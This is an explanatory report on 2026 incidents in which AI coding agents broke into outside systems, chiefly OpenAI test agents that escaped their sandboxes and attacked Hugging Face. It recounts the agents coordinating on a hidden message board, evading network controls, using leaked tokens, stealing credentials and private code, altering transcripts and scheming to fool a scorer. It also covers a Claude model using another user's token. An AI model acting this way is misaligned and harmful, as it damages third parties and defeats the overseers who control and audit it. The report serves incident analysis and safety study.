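# Break-ins by AI coding agents at outside software repositories: misconfiguration, misuse or design

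## What would it mean for a break-in to be misconfiguration, misuse or design?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write and run software over many steps, with little or no human help. The companies that develop these models test, among other things, how well they can break into computers. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had entered systems, accounts and code repositories of organisations that had no part in any test. The best documented case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by OpenAI's agents. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended".

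People who argue about these break-ins tend to attribute them to misconfiguration, misuse or design. Misconfiguration is a fault in a setup, misuse depends on what a user wanted, and design depends on what a developer wanted, so more than one can apply to the same break-in.

### How a coding agent works

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. On its own it produces only text. An agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", according to a common definition quoted in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), and the program that runs the loop is the harness. In the algorithm given in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the harness starts a history containing the task and sends it to the model with a list of available tools. If the model's response asks for a tool, such as one that runs a command, the harness runs it,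 adds the output to the history and queries the model again. If the response doesn't ask for a tool, the harness returns it as the final answer.

Developers therefore exercise much of their control through the harness. Its builders decide which tools the model gets and with what permissions, where the code runs, and which actions need a human's approval, as *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes. An update to the harness can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026). So attributing a break-in to "the agent" doesn't distinguish between the model, whose tendencies come from training, and the harness, which is ordinary software that people wrote and configured.

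Developers usually run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud, some of them without internet access. Total isolation is inconvenient because most software depends on packages, ready-made components that programmers download from public sources. OpenAI therefore ran its own installation of JFrog Artifactory, a commercial package server, which had internet access and fetched packages for the agents. The agents needed a credential (a password, key or token that grants access) to use the server, and OpenAI gave many of them the same one. This arrangement keeps agents offline only as long as the server does nothing for them except deliver packages.

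A code repository holds a software project's source files, configuration files, full change history, and side branches where programmers try things out. One person may be allowed only to read the code, another to propose changes through a pull request, and a third to merge changes into the main version, which other people's software may then use. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, stresses the difference between what an agent can read and what it can change or merge.

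Repositories also hold credentials that should never have been there. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user before it runs a command. If the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a file in the project folder, and some users then publish the folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public repositories by looking for that file. Deleting a secret may not help, because the repository's history keeps the old version. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a test in which the security company GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository. Its test agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including a key that the next commit had removed. The agent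 looked for credentials even when the prompt didn't mention them. It ran on a framework made for penetration testing, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary coding agents. The model declined to use the credentials it found.

### Why developers switch safeguards off

A released model usually comes with protections such as classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous requests and block them. If a model scores low on a hacking test with the classifiers on, it may lack the skill, or a classifier may have stopped it. Developers want to know about the skill before they decide how much protection the model needs, so they run capability evaluations with some safeguards off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind staff first test a model without mitigations and add them only if they find a dangerous capability.

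OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, when they attacked Hugging Face. *ExploitGym* (2026) presents 898 tasks built on real software flaws. In each, the agent is given a demonstration that the flaw exists and must turn it into a working exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers. In its 2026 alignment assessment of four break-ins by its Claude models, all during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic describes this practice as standard for such evaluations. The practice makes sense, but it relies heavily on the sandbox, because the developer has told the agent to attack something and removed most of what would normally hold it back.

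### Four explanations

Misconfiguration is a fault in the setup, such as excess access or a wrong target, that lets an agent reach what it should not. Misuse is when a person directs an agent, or hijacks someone else's, to gain access they know is unauthorised. Deliberate design is when a developer builds or trains an agent to break in. A fourth explanation is goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent can choose a break-in as a means to its task though no person wanted it. The cases of 2026 are hard to explain without this fourth category, and OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

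Shah and colleagues sort AI harms in a similar way, by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent. In their terms, goal-directed behaviour is misalignment if the agent knowingly went against the developer's intent, and a mistake if it did not know that harm would follow. They add that many real cases will fall into more than one area. In defining misuse, misalignment and mistakes, they assume that the developer does not want the harm. That is reasonable for a developer planning its own precautions, but an outside investigator cannot assume it and so needs to consider design as a separate possibility.

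Design should still be read narrowly, to cover only break-ins that the developer intended. A developer may want a model that is good at exploiting software, for instance to help defenders, without wanting it to enter a stranger's systems. A developer who knows that a break-in might happen and carries on anyway may be seriously at fault for taking that risk, but has not designed the break-in.

### Whose intent, and what grade of fault

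The person who gives the task, the developer and the model can each have intent. They are three separate parties when a business uses a commercial agent, but in a capability evaluation the developer often sets the task too, which leaves two. Saying that a model intends an outcome means that it chooses actions because they lead to that outcome and tries others when the first ones fail. This describes the model's behaviour and doesn't assume that it has experiences.

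Persistence of that kind does not rule out a human culprit. Help Net Security reports that in an intrusion Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an agent's requests for stored secrets failed on a technical detail, and the agent corrected them without help about 28 seconds later. The agent improvised the method, but it was carrying out an attack that people had started.

Accident, negligence and recklessness are grades of human fault. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of one. An accident is harm that happens despite reasonable care. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, instead describes negligent insiders as people who generally know the security rules and choose to ignore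 them, which is close to recklessness in the Code. The Code's distinction is more useful here because it depends on whether anybody knew of the risk, which emails and incident logs can often show.

Anthropic also uses the word "recklessness" about its models, to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In this sense, the word describes a tendency in the model, not how careful the people around it were.

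### An invented case: the stranger's repository

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to repair a billing program. The program relies on a library that a stranger maintains in a public repository, and the bug is in the library. The agent searches the web, finds an access token that the maintainer published by accident, and uses it to log in and fix the bug. We can keep these facts fixed and vary the other circumstances to see when the break-in would be misconfiguration, misuse or design.

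Suppose the job was an exercise in which engineers had built a mock library with a planted token. They told the agent that everything it could reach was part of the exercise and meant to cut off its internet access, but one wrong setting left the connection open. The agent found the real library, which had the same name, and broke into it. If nothing the agent saw distinguished the real library from the mock one, misconfiguration almost fully explains the break-in.

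The break-in would be misuse if an employee wanted to plant malicious code in the library, used the billing bug as a pretext, and told the agent to get in by any route it could find. It would also be misuse if an outsider had hidden instructions in a web page and the company's agent read and followed them. It would be design if the developer wanted an agent that enters other people's accounts and had rewarded it in training for doing so.

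A break-in could also happen without the wrong setting, the malicious employee or the rewards. In this version, the company deliberately gave the agent internet access so it could read documentation, and the agent's own account could not change the library. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, the agent notes that the token belongs to the maintainer and that the repair will fail without it. It then uses the token anyway. Goal-directed behaviour is the only explanation that fits this case.

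Anthropic reports a real case close to this last version in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a document on the model's testing. Staff asked the model to make a pull request on GitHub when it was not logged in. The model searched an internal system, found a misplaced token that it knew belonged to a different user, and used it instead of asking the user to log in. Anthropic calls unapproved actions of this kind, which solve a problem in a way the user did not intend, "overly agentic".

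A break-in can have more than one explanation. If the agent in the exercise with the wrong setting works out that the maintainer is a real outsider and uses the token anyway, the open connection is a misconfiguration and the decision to use the token is goal-directed behaviour. Misuse and misconfiguration can also combine, as when the malicious employee succeeds only because the agent had wider permissions than its work required.

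The degree of fault can change while the explanation stays the same. Suppose the company's logs had already shown the agent using strangers' tokens in three earlier runs. A manager who read the logs and continued because of a deadline was reckless. If she never opened them, though checking was her job, she was negligent. If there had been no such runs and no other warning, the break-in might be an accident on the human side. She did not want the break-in to happen in any of these cases, so none of them is design.

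| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | The settings differ from the plan; the agent had no sign that the target was real or off limits | The setup matched the plan; the agent carried on after clear signs that it was out of bounds | Isolate the agent, narrow its permissions, check the setup before each run |
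| Misuse | Someone's instructions, or text planted for the agent to read, call for the access | Complete logs show an ordinary task and no foreign instructions | Vet and monitor users; train models to refuse; harden agents against planted text |
| Deliberate design | Internal documents or training rewards aim at outside access; the developer exploits what the agent took | The developer tried to block such access and penalised it in training | Prohibition, outside inspection, liability |
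| Goal-directed behaviour | Nobody asked for the access; the agent treats it as a step towards its task; reruns reproduce it | The agent stops or asks once it learns that the access is unauthorised | Change the training; give the agent a way to stop or ask; monitor its reasoning and actions |

Some of this evidence is less reliable than it looks in a table, especially the agent's own reasoning text. Anthropic first described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. The company later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

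### The counterfactual test

One way to check whether a factor mattered is to ask whether the breach would have happened without it. Courts use much the same question, the "but for" test, to decide what caused an injury.

In the exercise with the wrong setting and the agent that knew better, the break-in needed an open connection, an exposed token, an agent willing to use the token, and the absence of any safeguard that would have blocked it. Removing any one of these four factors would have left the library untouched, so all four pass the test, and it is true both that the setup caused the break-in and that the model caused it. The test also cannot divide the blame, because removing any single factor prevents all the harm. If prevention measured each factor's share, the shares would add up to 400 per cent.

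Testing one factor at a time can also miss a real cause. If the maintainer had leaked two tokens, removing either one would change nothing, because the agent would use the other. Only removing both together would show that they mattered. OpenAI's case is somewhat similar. OpenAI reports that it blocked one vulnerable route through its package server on 5 and 6 July, and that by 8 July agents had reached the internet through the server by another route. The fact that closing one hole did not stop the breach does not show that holes in the server were irrelevant.

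This test can only be imagined for a human burglar, but it can be run on a coding agent because the model retains nothing between runs. *Inference after coding agents* explains that an experimenter can therefore reset the workspace and replay the task. Each replay involves fresh randomness, so the test compares how often the break-in happens with and without the factor. OpenAI built such an evaluation after the incident and found that the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with the harness and standing instructions of its ChatGPT product. However, "can" suggests a best case, and the comparison changes the harness and the instructions together, so it does not show which of them caused the drop. Anthropic reran its models from points inside the incident transcripts with edited evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target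 was a real company, and it proceeded much less often when given added clues that the attack was unauthorised. For Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation, the edits made it clearer that the environment was real. This hardly changed what the model did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Because the two models received different clues, the results show how much each model's conduct depended on one particular fact, but not how the models compare.

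When several factors pass the test, choosing among them requires a standard for what each should have been. Nobody blames oxygen for a house fire, even though the fire needs it, because air is supposed to be there. Exposed tokens are now nearly as ordinary as air, but a sandbox with an open connection is unusual, and so, one hopes, is an agent that uses a key it knows belongs to someone else. Anthropic applies both standards to its own incidents. It believes that none of them would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it maintains that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

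## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face in July 2026?

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. Several hundred of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run its public service. Most of the evidence comes from three investigations. OpenAI traced the agents' actions from inside its own network. Hugging Face used its own logs and others it recovered from an outside machine the agents had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's findings at length. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, read the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,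 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their results.

The researchers' agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the damage from their investigation, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The two companies' accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem (OpenAI, 2026). Times in all three investigations are in UTC.

### The impossible tasks and the message board

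In each ExploitGym task, an agent must exploit a named flaw in a program and prove it by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. abstatisticalconsulting points out in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* that an exploit relying on any other flaw counts as a failure under the benchmark's rules. Some of the named flaws turned out not to be exploitable, so an agent given one of those tasks could not pass without cheating. The benchmark's developers did not intend this, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited.

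OpenAI brought a rebuilt package server online on 6 July, after agents in earlier runs took control of the old one, and resumed its cyber evaluations the next day. It launched tens of thousands of agents in the new ExploitGym runs, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all fetched software from the same server, which did not hide one agent's activity from another. Agents that were looking for a way to cheat, usually because their task was impossible, noticed the others' downloads.

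On the evening of 8 July one of these agents, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, posted a request for help as the name of a folder it created on the package server. This required only the permissions an agent needs to install packages. Other agents replied in the same way, and within a few hours more than 50 had joined and sent over a thousand messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its chain of thought. Agents had left each other notes on the old server since May, and another board had appeared on the new server about five hours before PHASEONE10841's, but PHASEONE10841's became the main board for the attack.

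Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. They considered these flags unusable because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face.

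From the evening of 9 July, the agents on the board worked mostly on ways to fool the scorer. A second agent with the same task as the founder became the main organiser and gave out roughly a tenth of the board's assignments while it was active. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would help the others learn about the scorer. The agents became interested in Hugging Face through this work because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked.

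### From the sandbox to the internet

An agent first made contact with the outside world at 00:06 on 8 July, before the main board existed. It reached the public bug-tracking page of an open-source project through the package server, because the agents had found ways to make the server fetch things other than packages. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that contained their sandboxes. The second agent tried to reach the internet from its virtual machine. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent used the package server again to get around them.

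On the same day, the agents gained a base outside OpenAI. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had put an application online for CyberGym, another benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents first ran code on the application at 08:30. By 20:16, two of them had an interactive session with full control of the container, the isolated compartment where the application ran. Hugging Face calls this machine the "launchpad" of the attack and based its reconstruction on the logs it recovered there.

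At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found 14 working access tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tokens belonged to Hugging Face users. The agent confirmed that they allowed uploading as well as reading, and posted them on the message board. Agents spent much of the day trying to create accounts and requesting access to private datasets. At this point they had access to some users' accounts but no control over Hugging Face's own machines.

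### Inside Hugging Face's servers

The agents got in through Hugging Face's servers, which open and process the datasets that users upload. Early on 11 July, the agent that had posted the tokens uploaded a dataset designed to make the server processing it return some of the server's own files. The attack worked at 04:38. The files contained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which were on the message board by 05:04. After a second agent repeated the attack and posted its version, hundreds of agents dropped other projects and began uploading malicious datasets.

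At 16:07 an agent used a different weakness in the same processing system to make a Hugging Face server run a command. Until then the agents could only read what the servers returned. Later that day an agent installed a small program on the compromised servers that took instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face and saved the results there. In all, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers, the server units that process datasets.

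The agents then moved from single workers to the systems around them. An agent that controlled one worker gained root access (unrestricted control) on the machine that worker ran on. Shortly before midnight, the agent read a secret belonging to the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system. The secret allowed it to list about 54 destinations. It also gave what OpenAI calls "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to a cluster, which suggests that the agent could see what the cluster contained but not change it. Early on 12 July, other agents made changes in connected clusters. One started a program with access to its host machine's files in a cluster used for sandboxes, and another started a program in a second cluster.

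According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. If those hours began with the first command at 16:07, the agents had finished by about five the next morning. Counting from the first leaked file, they took about a day.

By the afternoon of 12 July, the agents had also obtained keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, production databases, internal messaging platform and code repositories, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. Around the start of that day, a large fraction of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including every central coordinator of the attack that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers do not know why. The remaining agents did the most serious damage to the code repositories after this.

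### The code repositories

"Repository" has two meanings in this case. Hugging Face's users keep datasets in repositories, and the agents wrote to several of these, partly to store what they had taken. Hugging Face also keeps its own software's source code in private repositories. These were behind a virtual private network (VPN), which admits approved outside machines to the company's internal network.

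The agents found a private key for the code repositories at 19:32 on 11 July and a key for the VPN less than an hour later. By 22:59 on 12 July they had used the VPN key to connect the Modal customer's container to the VPN and had listed the code repositories they could reach. Early on 13 July they downloaded four private ones, named moon-bot, moon-landing, workloads and xetcas. The moon-bot download contained the repository's full change history, including any secrets since deleted from the current code.

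On 13 July agents also used a stolen key to modify one private source repository, open a draft pull request and trigger the repository's automated workflow, a set of jobs that run when somebody proposes a change. The workflow then sent a signal over the network, which would have shown the agents that their code had run. OpenAI does not say who closed the pull request and deleted its branch. Nobody merged the change, and it did not reach a release or the production systems.

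Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. This fits OpenAI's account that the change never got beyond a draft. Users of Hugging Face's software were therefore not exposed to it. But code from the agents did run in Hugging Face's development system, even though nothing was merged.

The last action that Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 on 13 July, when its security team cut off the agents' access.

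### What the agents took, and what they left intact

Most of the private customer data the agents are known to have copied came from hacking benchmarks. On 12 July one agent downloaded a 16 MB private CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. Another used signing material stolen from Hugging Face to forge an access token and downloaded a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. That evening an agent brought the same file into OpenAI's environment through the package server.

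Hugging Face reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets and no other customer content. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges and solutions. The agents also read some operational records about searches of the dataset server. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the figure of five is easy to misread because it leaves out everything that belonged to Hugging Face itself, including its source code, credentials, an internal database and its clusters.

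It is less clear whether the agents got hold of any answers. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had obtained "test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". Hugging Face inferred that the intrusion was an attempt to steal solutions, and its technical report, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), describes the contents of the five datasets as challenge solutions. But Dubach notes that the company does not claim to have verified every file as an answer key.

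Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and they seem to have wanted information about the scorer more than answers. This account of the motive deserves more weight than Hugging Face's because the researchers could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer it from their actions. The theft doesn't seem to have helped the agents much. Their activity against Hugging Face fell on 12 July, partly because it had produced little they could use to trick the scorer, and by the end of 13 July they still had no general way to trick it.

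Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). But OpenAI reports that an agent reused a public dataset repository to store private data, so Hugging Face presumably means that the material its users had published was unchanged. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The known harm to Hugging Face was mainly the exposure of confidential information and the work of recovering from the intrusion. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

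### How many agents, and which models

About 1,200 agents took part in the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. But Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent joined, though some may have done so only briefly. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. The researchers relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to sort much of this material, so the percentages are estimates.

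Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the attack and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. The count of actions starts at 02:28 on 9 July, two days before the agents first obtained files from a server, so it includes preparations outside Hugging Face's machines. It omits any actions that Hugging Face could not recover. Dubach estimates that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

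Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier quotes, refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one. The 700 agents shared credentials, tools and an outside base, so they may well have looked like a single attacker to Hugging Face. Some agents benefited from the break-in without entering a server themselves. On the evening of 11 July, for example, one read the results that the compromised workers had left in a public dataset.

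The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, which ran in these tests with reduced safeguards. The other was an internal research model of comparable scale, whose training by OpenAI included being persistent and working with other agents. OpenAI called the research model "pre-release" in its first announcement, but clarified a week later that it was a prototype never intended for the public.

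OpenAI reports that the research model primarily drove the intrusion. Agents running on it found the 14 tokens, built the first malicious dataset and gained root access on the production machine. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model, took fewer confirmed actions and mostly used routes that were already open. One checked some leaked user credentials and created a new repository on Hugging Face. Another used the same technique to run commands on a different production worker and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to read the cluster's secrets. A third copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. A fourth used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models.

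On 19 July, agents broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and another unreleased model was involved. That activity did not contribute to the breach of Hugging Face.

### Other organisations the agents reached

According to Axios, the Modal customer had left its CyberGym application open, so anyone on the internet could run code inside its sandboxes. OpenAI agrees that the application required no login, but also reports that an agent had to exploit it to gain full control of the container. The agents then used the customer's container as a base for the attack on Hugging Face, where they relayed requests, queried other companies' services with leaked credentials and published results. Modal has said that its platform and the isolation between its customers were not compromised.

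The other company whose service the agents used most, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", stores software packages and container images for its users. On 9 July the agents found a leaked credential for one user's account in an archive of a public text-sharing site. Until 13 July they used the account to store stolen credentials, data from Hugging Face and attack code. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent also added a label to an existing repository there. On 13 July agents used a package stored in the account to take control of OpenAI's own package server. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond the use of this one account.

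In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said its agents had entered four accounts, each on a different outside service, during the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one to relay traffic and another to store data. These two seem to be the accounts of the Modal customer and the user of Organization 1. The agents only read from the other two accounts, neither of which contributed to the attack. They also used free web tools, such as text-sharing and screenshot services, without breaking into them. The update also mentions "a few accounts" that agents had accessed during other evaluations.

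## How did investigators trace the attack and read the agents' reasoning?

Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI didn't realise the agents were its own until 20 July, after it found Hugging Face's credentials among files its agents had stored. Most of what is publicly known about the agents' reasoning comes from an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, in which three researchers read the transcripts largely with the help of AI.

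### An attack with no known owner

Hugging Face uses language models to sort signals from its security systems, and it discovered the attack when this process connected several suspicious signals. Much of the attack took place on a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

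On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. It described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and a harness that looked like one built for security research. It did not know which model the agents used, but said it could be a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. Both would have meant misuse by an outside attacker, but the developer itself was running the models.

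To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face gave AI agents its log of the attacker's actions. The agents put together a timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours rather than the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this job, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. It said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, but it advised other defenders to have a model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models,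 sees the episode as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its trusted access programme for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's filters also interfered with the METR and Redwood researchers' analysis, until OpenAI gave them a version of the model without the filters.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It already had some evidence of what its agents could do. On 27 June a monitoring tool had reported a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections, inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When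 the server failed a week later, OpenAI investigated again, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

On 19 July, while agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. This alert, which was unrelated to Hugging Face, eventually exposed the agents. Investigators followed the activity to the user account at Organization 1, the software storage company, where the agents had been keeping stolen material. On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from the account and contacted Hugging Face again.

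Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 storage account. Two unrelated attackers might steal the same credential by chance, but they would be very unlikely to also use the same storage account and leave traces of the same server. The attribution is very well supported because it rests on matching records that the two companies had collected separately. The transcripts later confirmed it by showing agents carrying out the attack.

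OpenAI made the connection a week after Hugging Face cut off the agents. The agents sent many of their requests through outside machines rather than directly from OpenAI, which probably contributed to the delay. Other requests did come directly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues report that on 10 July, the day before the break-in, some agents found that Hugging Face was rejecting them as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server.

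### The public accounts and their corrections

OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That wording gives OpenAI too much credit because, according to its later technical report, the internal alert concerned a different break-in and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to make the connection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

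Executives elsewhere in the industry wanted more detail. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face published its reconstruction first, on 27 July, and according to Fortune (2026) it was 23 pages long.

Hugging Face then corrected parts of its reconstruction. According to Dubach, it revised the stated duration of the campaign and the description of the datasets, and on 30 July corrected its statements about third parties. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation. Such corrections are normal when a company publishes within two weeks of an attack, but they are a reason to prefer later versions of these documents to the first press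 reports.

OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what the agents had done. OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, while METR and Redwood worked on different terms.

### What METR and Redwood agreed to investigate

METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, which ended on 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen beforehand.

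The agreement set seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

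The first six closely resemble questions METR had published the day before in a proposal for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The researchers' scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour, how to correct it, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned remedies.

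OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The period began on the day OpenAI says a model first gained administrator access to the package server. It excluded the message boards that agents had used during training in May and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had set off the alert. The researchers therefore could not check OpenAI's account of how it detected its agents. Only the part about the matching evidence has any support from outside the company, through Hugging Face.

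METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, which the researchers value at roughly $400,000. They spent the credits on analysing the incident, so these were hardly a fee, but they made the researchers dependent on OpenAI for their main tool as well as their data.

### How complete the transcripts were

During the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. Its staff had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Even if OpenAI was acting in good faith, its selection could have left out something important, so the researchers tested how complete it was. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only three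 to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

The researchers had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the data they had because a complete set would take much longer to assemble. After the check, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts. This time the set included every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the location of the main message board. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, this made about 1,300 transcripts.

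The researchers then repeated their check on 100 new messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and the probable author of six more. They concluded that agents in the collection had written well over 95 per cent of the messages on the board. Many transcripts have gaps, so the collection covers a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself.

Before the third visit, the researchers were unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The extra data from that visit gave them a nearly complete set, so they could see who had written and read each message and piece together how the agents' large joint projects had developed.

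The transcripts did not record when each action took place. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. To test the method, they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The test is easier than the real task because known times tend to cluster, so the order of events is less certain where an agent rarely checked the time.

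The researchers also could not be certain that the records were genuine. Agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control over the package server to edit or delete messages. The researchers think it unlikely that the agents changed the board in any way that matters, because the deletion attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to alter it.

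An agent that expects somebody to read its chain of thought might write it to please the reader. These agents seemed to assume that even the scorer would ignore their reasoning, and a search of all the transcripts found no plans to manipulate the chain of thought. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. An agent's private reasoning is better evidence than a statement made for an audience, though it may leave out some of what influenced the agent.

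### An analyst that had taken part in the attack

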